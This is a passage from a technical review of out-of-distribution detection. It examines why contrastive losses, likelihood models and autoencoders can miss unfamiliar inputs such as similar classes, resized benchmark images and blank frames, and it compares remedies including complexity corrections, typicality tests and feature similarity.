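Some details of the setup may have affected the comparison. SimCLR's positives included randomly rotated copies, and Tack and colleagues had found that using rotation this way lowers AUROC on CIFAR-10. The positives also included copies with altered colours, and colour probably matters for food. The labelled classifier trained with the same transformations, but its labels rewarded it for keeping the features that distinguished the classes. However, the researchers chose the best stage of SimCLR's training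 with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs labels, so this choice should have favoured SimCLR.

The same methods did better when the classes looked less alike. With a quarter of the CIFAR-10 classes held out, SimCLR with Mahalanobis distance reached 77.6%, compared with 85.3% for the labelled classifier. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 70.2% and 78.3%. SimCLR detected far OOD inputs almost perfectly. When it was trained on faces, cars or food and tested on CIFAR-10 images, its nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC between 98.1% and 99.8%.

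Yang and colleagues accept unlabelled detectors in several situations:

- The consequences of blindness are harmless. If the aim is to find any disease at all, it doesn't matter that a detector treats a new disease like a known one.
- No new classes can appear. A complete collection of Second World War aircraft will not become outdated.
- The operator expects only near and far OOD inputs.
- The training task depends on the same features as the classes.

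### What the results imply for the loss

The unlabelled scores in the table are all distances between features, except for the diffusion model's reconstruction error. If the features contained no information about the expression, the loss would fail too, because it is computed from them.

But a distance score close to 50% doesn't prove that the features lack the information. The distance may mostly reflect other differences, such as lighting or the angle of the head. *Domain Feature Collapse* treats poor detection as evidence of low mutual information, but Fano's inequality doesn't justify that inference. In principle, the loss could separate inputs that a distance score does not, and the reverse is also possible, as in the earlier test with eyeglasses.

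The diffusion result is the closest to a direct test. The model fills in parts of an image that have been hidden in a checkerboard pattern, and the score is the difference between the original and the reconstruction. Its AUROC was between 51.6% and 55.3% on the three data sets with either of the two measures of difference. A model that can fill in the missing parts of a happy face can apparently do the same for an angry one. This is good evidence that a score based on how well a model does its task can fail to detect adjacent classes, but it doesn't show how a contrastive loss would perform.

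An operator can test this by fitting a linear classifier to the trained network's features, using a small labelled sample of the known classes. If the classifier's accuracy is near chance, the loss is unlikely to detect a new class of the same kind. If its accuracy is high, the operator can retrain the network without one known class, then compare the loss on that class with the loss on new images of the remaining classes. Repeating this with several classes reduces the risk of relying on one that is unusually easy to detect. When Tack and colleagues trained CSI on lorries, its AUROC was at least 96.2% for eight of the other CIFAR-10 classes but only 72.3% for cars, which share wheels, windows and roads with lorries.

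### How benchmarks hide the failure

Most benchmarks take their OOD images from a different data set, so these images may differ from the normal ones in many ways besides class. A detector can then do well by detecting a difference unrelated to what the images show.

Tack and colleagues found a clear example in two widely used sets of OOD images, which Liang, Li and Srikant had released. Their creators had shrunk photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and from ImageNet to the size of CIFAR-10 images. The resizing was faulty and left artificial noise in the results. To show how much this mattered, Tack and colleagues scored images without a neural network. They added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

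$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}} \left(x^{(i)} - x^{(j)}\right)^2$$

The anomaly score was the difference between this total and its average over the training images. They then made new test sets with correct resizing. The table shows AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

| Method | LSUN, faulty | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, faulty | ImageNet, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel differences, no network | 95.7% | 44.1% | 90.5% | 52.8% |
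| Rotation prediction | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| GOAD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.8% | 83.3% |
| CSI | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |
| Classifier trained with labels | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% |

Counting pixel differences worked better than rotation prediction on the faulty LSUN images. On the corrected images, counting pixel differences was slightly worse than guessing, so the correction had removed the noise. Rotation prediction lost 11.5 points after the correction and CSI lost 7.2, while a classifier trained with labels lost only 3.2. Rotation prediction had seemed about as good as that classifier on the faulty images, but it was about ten points worse on the corrected ones.

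The corrected sets contain different photographs from the originals, so resizing may not explain all of these drops. But the fall in the pixel score from 95.7% to 44.1% leaves little doubt that resizing is the main cause. Results on the original resized sets, which many older papers report, are therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar content.

Correct resizing doesn't remove every shortcut. The pixel score also reached 85.9% on photographed house numbers, another standard test for detectors trained on CIFAR-10. These images had no fault, but they are smoother or rougher than CIFAR-10 photographs. On CIFAR-100, the pixel score reached only 52.1%, so a detector that does well there must be using something else. The pixel score takes a few lines of code and is worth running on any OOD set before crediting a detector for a high AUROC.

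### Familiar backgrounds

A contrastive model can also learn to rely on the background of an image. Two crops of a photo of a bird in a forest may share little except leaves, so the foliage helps the model match them. Crops of an unfamiliar plant or animal in front of similar foliage may then be just as easy to match.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues gave this explanation for CADet's weak result on iNaturalist plants. When they applied the same score to a network trained with labels, AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 83.4% to 95.3%. Training with labels does less to make a network represent backgrounds, unless they help predict the class. On ImageNet-O, however, the contrastive network did better, with 82.3% compared with 70.7%. Backgrounds alone can't explain both results, and the researchers present their explanation as an untested conjecture.

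They suggest changing the background when making positives, so that the model learns to ignore it. The detector would then miss unusual backgrounds, which they consider less important in most deployed systems. This would do more harm than good in a car that has to notice a flooded road.

An operator can check for the problem by pasting unfamiliar objects onto familiar backgrounds, and familiar objects onto unfamiliar ones. Pasting leaves visible edges that may raise the loss by themselves, so the comparison should include familiar objects pasted onto familiar backgrounds as a baseline. If only a new background raises the loss above this baseline, the detector is responding mainly to the background.

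### What labels can fix

Yang and colleagues suggest that a few labels could prevent complete blindness by making the task depend partly on the classes. They did not test this, and they say the number needed is still unknown. The labels must also mark the distinction the detector needs, because labelling faces by name would only make the network more likely to ignore expressions.

Labels can improve detection even when the network is trained without them. Keshtmand and colleagues trained a contrastive network on CIFAR-10 without labels and used CIFAR-100 as OOD. A density estimate that ignored the classes had an AUROC of 57.6%, while a Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, computed from the same network's features, reached 78.4%. The two scores also differ in other ways, so labels may not account for the whole improvement.

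Detection on this pair improved when training also used labels. Supervised contrastive learning, which treats other images of the same class as an image's positives, reached 90.2% with the class-based distance, and an ordinary classifier reached 87.5%. On far OOD inputs, the network trained without labels was sometimes the best of the three. It reached 98.8% on handwritten digits, compared with 95.1% for supervised contrastive training and 93.1% for the classifier.

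The supervised contrastive loss is hard to use as an anomaly score because its positives depend on the image's label, and a new image has no label. An operator could compute the loss for each known class and take the lowest, but that would be close to measuring the distance to the nearest class. In practice, adding labels usually means giving up the training loss as the anomaly score.

#### Training on both objectives

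Training on labels can also make a model miss OOD inputs, because a classifier only needs to learn the features that separate its classes. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with points in a plane. Horizontal position is enough to tell the two classes apart, and the OOD points differ only in vertical position. A density estimate on the classifier's features had an AUROC of 67%. When the network was also trained on a contrastive loss, its features kept both coordinates and AUROC rose to 100%.

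They applied the same idea to images, training the network on the SimCLR loss alone for many epochs, then for fewer epochs on the sum of that loss and a classification loss. They also used label smoothing, which sets the target for the right class slightly below 100% and makes the features of each class cluster more tightly. They computed the anomaly score from a density estimate for each class. The table shows what each part contributed to AUROC.

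| Training | CIFAR-10 normal, CIFAR-100 OOD | CIFAR-100 normal, CIFAR-10 OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 81.1% | 63.9% |
| With label smoothing | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| With contrastive training | 90.9% | 72.1% |
| With both | 92.9% | 78.3% |

In the first test, contrastive training added 9.8 points to the plain classifier but 2.1 points to the classifier with label smoothing. Most of the improvement on that pair was therefore available without contrastive training.

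It also made the results more consistent. When Winkens and colleagues retrained the plain classifier from different random weights, an OOD image's rank among the normal images typically shifted by about 21 percentage points. With both additions, the shift fell to about 11 points. They suggest that chance determines whether a plain classifier learns the features needed to detect OOD inputs.

Winkens and colleagues acknowledge that joint training can't guarantee that the network learns the right features. Their network was trained on CIFAR-10, which includes cars and lorries, and its worst mistakes were mostly on pickup trucks and buses. The plain classifier scored one pickup truck as more anomalous than 49% of normal images, while the jointly trained network scored it as more anomalous than only 8%. The researchers picked these examples because the jointly trained network did badly on them,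 so they don't show that joint training makes pickup trucks harder to detect on average.

#### When labels make the model blind to the domain

*Domain Feature Collapse* applies the label blindness argument to classifiers. If every training image is a medical scan, knowing that an image is a scan doesn't help predict the disease, so a network that compresses fully would discard that information. The paper reports that models trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like scans. The proof has the same gap as before, but the experiment shows the problem occurs in practice.

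Fine-tuning a pretrained network with labels did not solve the problem. Across the paper's single-domain data sets, one such network had an FPR95 of 38.9% on images from outside the domain, compared with 32.9% for supervised contrastive training from scratch. These results are not evidence against the joint training of Winkens and colleagues, because that method also requires the network to distinguish individual images of the same class.

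Leaving a pretrained network's weights fixed had the opposite effect. Its FPR95 was 0.9% for images from outside the domain but 79.7% for unseen classes within it. The paper therefore recommends a detector with two stages:

1. A fixed DINOv2 encoder measures how far the image is from its 50th nearest training image. The detector flags the image if this distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of training images pass.
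2. A detector that uses features from a network trained with labels checks the remaining images for unseen classes.

If the first stage wrongly flags 1% of normal images and the second flags 5%, the total false-alarm rate is at most 6%. A contrastive model trained without labels might also work as the first stage, given SimCLR's results on far OOD inputs, though *Domain Feature Collapse* warns that such methods need adapting to each domain.

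The second stage may not need more elaborate training with labels. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared four training objectives that use labels on the same network architecture. The ordinary classification loss gave the most consistent AUROC on near and far OOD inputs, but each objective used its own scoring rule and the comparison did not include contrastive training.

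#### Captions as a substitute for labels

Pretraining on captioned images in effect exposes a model to many labels. Yang and colleagues tested one such model, CLIPN, by giving it the names of the known classes without training it on the images. With one of its three scoring rules, CLIPN had an AUROC of 81.1% on cars and 84.9% on food, higher than the classifier trained with labels. On facial expressions, the same rule had an AUROC of 44.2%, and the best of the three reached only 58.7%.

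The difference comes from the captions. Many captions in the pretraining data name the make and model of a car, and many name dishes. Images captioned "angry" often show no face, and one shows a fist. Pretraining therefore helps when its captions describe the distinction that matters to the operator. It is also hard to say what counts as unfamiliar to such a model. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that unseen classes are no longer a workable definition of OOD for models trained on such open-ended data. An operator can still hold out classes that matter in an application, but a good result may mean that the model was trained on them during pretraining.

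## Unfamiliar inputs that are easier to predict than the training data

An angry face gets a low loss because it shares the features that the model learned from other faces. An unfamiliar input can also get a low loss without resembling the training data at all, if it is so simple that the task becomes easy. The extreme case is a blank image, such as a frame from a camera with its lens cap on. Any two crops of a blank image are identical, so every encoder, trained or not, gives them the same embedding. Their similarity is exactly 1, which is the highest that any two crops of a car could reach.

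The photograph of clear sky in an earlier example was almost as easy to predict as the training data. With the same settings and a similarity of 0.1 to the cars used as negatives, a blank image has a SimCLR loss of 0.40, lower than the car photograph's 0.47. A high similarity to the negatives could raise the blank image's loss, but training on cars does not ensure that similarity.

### What makes an input easy

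Researchers have studied this problem most in likelihood models, which learn to assign a high probability to their training data. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood, usually given in bits per dimension, which is the average number of bits an ideal code based on the model would need for each number in an image. A lower loss means the model assigns the input a higher probability, so the loss can serve directly as an anomaly score.

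For inputs from any source *Q*, the average loss of a model *P*<sub>θ</sub> splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[-\log P_\theta(x)\right] = \mathbb{H}(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

The entropy ℍ(*Q*) measures how unpredictable the source is, even for a perfect model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much a model's poor fit to the source adds to the loss. Detection requires only the divergence, but the loss also includes the entropy. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) builds on a version of this equation that subtracts the loss on one source from the loss on another.

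Suppose photographs have an entropy of 3.0 bits per dimension and a misfit of 0.4, while images of house numbers have an entropy of 1.4 and a misfit of 1.0. The model fits the house numbers much worse, but their loss is lower, at 2.4 compared with 3.4 for the photographs.

### The likelihood reversal

Those figures are invented, but the two losses are close to real ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that computes an image's exact likelihood by turning the image into a point in a simple distribution through reversible steps. Its average loss was 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images, 2.39 on house numbers (the SVHN data set) and 0.59 on images of a single colour. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about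 3,300 bits per image.

The same reversal occurred with other data. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing had a loss of 2.96 on new clothing and 1.83 on handwritten digits. Nalisnick and colleagues also found the reversal in two other kinds of likelihood model. Stopping the training early would not have prevented it, and averaging the likelihoods of five models barely changed it. However, the reversal occurred in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

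Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured an AUROC of 8.3% for this pair with both Glow and PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones. This means a random house number received a higher anomaly score than a random photograph in only one comparison out of twelve. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 91.7%, but both models would then never detect random noise, which they detected perfectly with the original score.

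### Competing explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the reversal by how widely the pixel values vary. If two sources have the same average image *x*₀, the difference in their average log-likelihoods is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

where *p*\* is the training distribution, *q* is the other source, and the Σs are their covariance matrices. Near a peak of the density the curvature term is negative, so a source that varies less gets a higher likelihood. Take a standard normal distribution, whose log density falls by *x*²/2 away from the centre. Data with a variance of 1 lose 0.5 on average, and data with a variance of 0.8 lose only 0.4. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference adds up to 307.

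House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but a lower variance in all three colour channels. For a simplified version of Glow, the formula predicts that house numbers will get a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, whatever values the network's weights take. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood. But the formula is a crude approximation and covers only the simplified model.

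Serrà and colleagues instead attribute these high likelihoods to the images' low complexity. They started with random noise and replaced larger and larger blocks of pixels with their average, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose at every step. They then measured the complexity of images from many data sets by their size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the log-likelihood ranged from −0.90 to −0.96. PNG file size alone, used as an anomaly score for house numbers, had an AUROC of 7.7%, almost the same as a trained neural network's 8.3%.

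A third explanation is that the models are imperfect. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. A perfect model would therefore give house numbers a density of zero, and its likelihood would separate the two sources completely. They add that even a model that generates good images and has a good likelihood on held-out data can wrongly give house numbers a high likelihood.

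These accounts are compatible, because the reversal needs both a simple source and a model whose misfit is too small. House numbers have low entropy, as the complexity account implies. But if they never occur in the training distribution, a perfect model would have an infinite misfit on them, and their entropy would not matter. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, suggest that flows have too small a misfit because they learn local correlations between pixels that aren't specific to the training images. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in photographs of dogs, and even more so in photographs of house numbers.

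Kim and Yoon showed that the content of the images matters little by adding random noise to the house numbers but not to the photographs. AUROC was close to 100% once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A person would hardly notice that much noise. The noise probably increased both the entropy and the misfit, so we can't tell from this experiment which account is right.

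### A complexity correction in numbers

Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size *L*(*x*), also in bits per dimension, from the loss:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A high *S* suggests an OOD input. The table uses average losses that they report for PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, with invented compressed sizes.

| Images | Loss | Compressed size (invented) | Corrected score *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
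| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.21 | 4.20 | −1.99 |
| House numbers | 1.19 | 2.40 | −1.21 |
| Single colour | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Random noise | 8.22 | 8.00 | 0.22 |

Judged by loss alone, single-colour images look the most familiar. After the correction, the photographs have the lowest score, because the model was trained on photographs and encodes them in fewer bits than a general-purpose compressor does. For a single colour or noise, the model needs slightly more bits than the compressor.

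In their experiments, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 8.3% to 95.0% with Glow and to 92.9% with PixelCNN++. With PNG, a weaker compressor than the one used for those figures, both models reached only 78.7%. The correction did little for unfamiliar images similar in complexity to the training images. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, the AUROC for PixelCNN++ rose from 52.6% to 53.5%.

### Autoencoders that rebuild anomalies

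An autoencoder's reconstruction error can fail in a related way, because the autoencoder may also accurately rebuild inputs that are far from the normal data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) starts with a network with no nonlinear units. Suppose every normal row of a table contains the same number twice, from (1, 1) to (5, 5). An autoencoder that compresses each row to one number can store the average and output it twice. It turns (3, 4) into (3.5, 3.5), an error that a detector could notice. But it rebuilds (1000, 1000) perfectly, even though that row is far from every normal row.

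In general, a linear autoencoder learns a flat surface through the data and projects every input onto it. An input already on the surface is returned unchanged, so its reconstruction error is zero however far it is from the training data. Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative values and pass positive ones through. Beyond the edge of the training data, there may be no more units to switch on or off. The network then behaves linearly from there on and can also fail to detect distant inputs.

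Bouman and Heskes also trained a convolutional autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, compressing each image to two numbers. They searched for pairs of numbers that had a low reconstruction error but were not close to the pairs for any training images, then decoded one into an image. This image resembled none of the three digits, yet its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, had an error of 0.022 on an image that mixed the two digits, compared with at least 1.61 on the training images.

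This proves that such images exist but not that an operator will encounter them. The decoder produced both images, so they are among the easiest for it to rebuild. Whether the problem appeared also depended on the choice of digits, the random initial weights and even the number of passes through the training data. It is therefore hard to rule out, because a clean test after one training run is weak evidence about the next. The same search can be used to check an autoencoder with a small code, where it takes little compute. For larger codes, Bouman and Heskes suggest a gradient-based search.

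### Why tables mostly escape

A normalizing flow's likelihood detects anomalies well in tabular data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple flow against 13 other detectors on 47 data sets. The flow had the highest average AUROC, at 85.8%. Internal contrastive learning reached 82.1% and NeuTraL AD 80.8%. They chose each method's settings to maximise this average, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

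The flow's AUROC fell below 50% on only one of the 47 data sets. On that one, which describes yeast proteins, it scored 46.5%, and eight of the other 13 detectors also scored below 50%. The count of one in 47 is better evidence of how often the reversal occurs than the study's formal criterion, by which it never occurred. The criterion is hard to meet because every detector that beats the flow must do so by a clear margin, so a single near-tie rules out a reversal.

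Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the difference from images. The first is that tables have fewer dimensions, so small differences in entropy add up less. Suppose the loss on anomalies is on average 0.1 lower per column than on normal rows, and varies independently across columns with a standard deviation of 1. With 20 columns, the total gap is 2 and the standard deviation of the total is 4.5, which gives an AUROC of 38%. With 3,072 columns, the gap is 307 and the standard deviation is 55, so the AUROC is almost zero.

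They tested this by reducing images to fewer components before training a flow. With faces as the normal data and house numbers as OOD, AUROC rose from 12.1% with 1,024 components to 47.1% with 30. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it rose only from 23.1% to 31.4%, so dimension can't be the whole explanation. Using fewer components also worsened detection in a case where likelihood had worked. With house numbers as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, AUROC fell from 99.2% to 85.2%.

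The other reason is that the columns of a table are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues estimated how many directions the data really varies in. Their estimates were at most 2% of the number of pixel values for four image data sets, and between 39% and 81% of the number of columns for the four tables they list. A wide table with strongly related columns, such as gene-expression data, may therefore behave more like images.

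This also suggests that likelihood could be used on images by fitting the flow to features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. The flow beat the other deep detectors on nine of ten sets of image and text features. Hard tasks remained difficult, though, and it reached only 58.4% on features of house numbers with some digits as anomalies.

### Which contrastive scores remain exposed

The likelihood reversal does not fully carry over to self-supervised image detectors. With CIFAR-10 as normal and house numbers as OOD, Tack and colleagues measured an AUROC of 97.6% for rotation prediction and 99.8% for CSI, the detector that uses rotated copies as negatives. A likelihood model's loss sums over every pixel, so a smooth image lowers it at thousands of pixels. A rotation classifier predicts only how each view was rotated, and smoothness alone doesn't reveal which way up a house number is.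 These results don't prove that the networks recognised unfamiliar content, since the simple pixel score described in the previous section also did well on the same images.

A blank image shows more clearly which scores are at risk. Its four rotated copies are identical, so a classifier must give all of them the same probabilities *q*₁ to *q*₄. These add up to 1, which means that

$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\log q_k \;\geq\; \log 4 \approx 1.39$$

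On a blank image, the average loss can't be lower than the loss from guessing, whatever the network has learned. Any detector that has learned its task well should therefore score the image as highly anomalous.

Other objectives whose wrong answers come from the input itself have the same protection. If a contrastive loss uses an image's own rotated copies as negatives, a blank image's positive and negatives all have similarity 1. In internal contrastive learning, a table row that repeats one value has identical windows, so the model can't identify the missing one. When NeuTraL AD makes views by masking, it can't distinguish the views of an all-zero recording.

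Scores that get their negatives elsewhere, or use none, have no such protection:

- **In-similarity alone.** A blank image gets the best possible score.
- **SimCLR loss with stored ID negatives.** The crops match perfectly, and a blank image that is unlike the stored images gets an even lower loss.
- **Patch matching with stored negatives.** The risk is greatest when a defect leaves a smooth area, for example where a component is missing. Patches there match their neighbours well.
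- **CADet.** The out-similarity counts against a blank image, but it may not count enough.

CADet's test crops have a fixed size and no colour changes, so a blank image has an in-similarity of exactly 1, compared with a reported average of 0.972 for ImageNet. With the weight γ at 0.22, the blank image's out-similarity would have to fall from the reported ImageNet average of 0.321 to about 0.19 just to bring its score down to that of a typical ImageNet image. That drop is three standard deviations, about three times the drop for ImageNet-O.

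Feature distances and density estimates don't depend on how well two crops match, but they can still fail on simple images, as Keshtmand and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

Some unfamiliar inputs also make rotation easy to predict. Suppose a model trained on photographs of cars has learned that the sky is bright and the road is dark. An image that fades from white at the top to black at the bottom contains no car, but the model can easily predict its rotation. Each kind of simple input is therefore worth testing separately, including blank images, gradients, stripes and blurred photographs.

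### Familiar inputs that nobody could predict

The entropy term also causes the opposite error. Normal inputs that are inherently hard to predict get a high loss however well the model has learned them. Suppose a model predicts which way each car will turn at a road junction. If half the cars turn left and half turn right, with no signal beforehand, the best possible prediction is 50% for each, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. An unfamiliar scene in which nothing moves might have a loss of 0.1. The detector would flag the ordinary junction and accept the unfamiliar scene.

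A model that predicts a position instead of probabilities has the same problem. If the car is equally likely to end up one metre to the left or one metre to the right, predicting the middle gives the lowest expected squared error, but that error is always one square metre. In a contrastive task, two crops of a busy street may share almost nothing, so their loss can stay high even after the model has trained on thousands of such streets.

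More training data would not help, because the model already gives the right answer. The held-out subgroup losses described earlier would reveal the problem, but they would look the same if the model hadn't learned the subgroup. Training several models from different initial weights can help distinguish the two cases. The models should all predict 50% for each direction at a familiar junction, but their predictions are more likely to differ on an unfamiliar scene. This method doesn't help with a blank image, because every encoder matches its crops perfectly.

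### Prediction loss as a running alarm

Both errors matter when a detector monitors a stream of data. The driving-video predictor that Pavuluri and colleagues tested in 2026 could monitor a stream by scoring each clip in turn. Their results suggest that it could detect a new camera or city but would be nearly useless for detecting reckless driving on familiar streets.

A system that scored one clip every two seconds would score 1,800 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce 90 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several high scores in a row before raising an alarm would remove isolated errors, but not those from a busy junction, which stays unpredictable for as long as the car is there. A covered lens, however, could go undetected, because its constant black picture might be easier to predict than any real street.

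*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found this kind of failure in a likelihood model of brain recordings. The study smoothed electroencephalogram (EEG) signals by resampling them. The model consistently gave the smoothed signals a higher likelihood than the normal ones, and gave the most heavily smoothed the highest. It also gave high likelihoods to segments with completely flat channels, which a detached electrode might produce. A detector that flags only low likelihoods would miss this kind of equipment failure.

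Robots face another difficulty because they can compute a prediction error only after the event, when they may already have dropped something. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, the 2025 robot-safety study whose threshold rule appeared earlier, instead measures how uncertain the robot's world model is. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, so the robot can check this uncertainty before it acts. The study uses only the uncertainty that comes from limited training data, which should avoid false alarms in situations that are familiar but random.

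### How well the remedies work

The complexity correction is a form of likelihood ratio, which subtracts the loss of a second, more general model from the loss of the original model. The correction uses the compressor as the second model. Other versions train a background model, for example on randomly altered copies of the training images. An input that is easy for both models to predict is then no longer scored as familiar.

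Typicality tests flag an input if its loss is unusually high or unusually low. They flag low losses because, in high dimensions, samples can be rare where the density is highest. For example, a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 units (√3,072) away from it. A point at the centre is therefore atypical, even though it has the highest density.

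Serrà and colleagues tried a simple two-sided score, the distance between an input's log-likelihood and the average. With Glow, it raised AUROC from 2.4% to 96.3% for single-colour images and from 8.3% to 84.5% for house numbers, but lowered it from 62.1% to 45.8% for photographs of faces. A two-sided test treats an input with average loss as the most normal input possible, even if it is OOD.

Kim and Yoon compared the main remedies using the same kind of flow on ten pairs of data sets. The table shows the AUROC for four of these pairs, with the normal data named first. The typicality test in the table compares the loss with its average, and the combined method fits a density to several statistics at once.

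| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, faces | Faces, CIFAR-10 | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% | 97.9% |
| Complexity correction | 79.4% | 62.5% | 57.4% | 34.1% |
| Typicality | 88.7% | 36.3% | 60.8% | 96.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 85.1% | 70.2% | 18.3% | 8.7% |
| Combined statistics | 89.2% | 40.5% | 68.5% | 99.2% |
| Similarity to training images | 99.5% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

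Every remedy based on the flow fixed most of the well-known failure on house numbers, but each did worse than chance on some other pair of datasets. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports a similar trade-off with a different kind of model, trained on pictures of clothing. The complexity correction raised AUROC for handwritten digits from 16.5% to 93.2%, but lowered it for random noise from 100% to 49.0%. An operator who tests a remedy only on house numbers may therefore miss a failure that it introduces on other inputs.

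The last row of the table doesn't use the likelihood. It scores each image by its highest feature similarity to any training image, using a network pretrained on ImageNet. Kim and Yoon's method adds noise to each image before the flow scores it, with more noise for images that are less similar to the training data. This method reached 99.2% on house numbers, but similarity alone did slightly better. The method did just as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In a simulation where similarity had an AUROC of about 76%, the full method reached 78% to 82%. The likelihood can therefore help when the features are weak, but there is little reason to use it with good pretrained features.

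No single score can detect OOD inputs from every source. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved this even for scores computed from the true training distribution. Suppose four images each have a probability of 10% under that distribution. A faulty source might produce one of them 40% of the time, never produce the other three, and otherwise match the training distribution. Its images would have the same distribution of likelihoods as the training data, so a test that uses the likelihood of one image at a time couldn't tell the two sources apart.

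*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to show that two different OOD sources can also have identical scores. Its method, DISC, therefore keeps many measurements instead of one. DISC uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, and compares each image with its denoised versions at several noise levels. One measure of structure separated flipped and partly blacked-out images from normal ones, while a measure of perceived similarity was more sensitive to images from a different data set. Using several measurements reduces this problem, but two sources could still match on all of them.

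For a contrastive detector, an operator could try a correction like the likelihood ratio by also scoring each input with an untrained copy of the network. Suppose two crops of a car have similarity 0.9 in the trained network and 0.6 in the untrained one, so training accounts for 0.3. For a blank image, both similarities are 1, so training accounts for nothing. In principle this would catch blank inputs, but it could fail on other pairs of training and OOD data, as the likelihood remedies do, so it needs testing on both simple and complex OOD inputs. To catch only blank frames and flat signals, it is more reliable to check each input before it reaches the network and flag it if its values barely vary.
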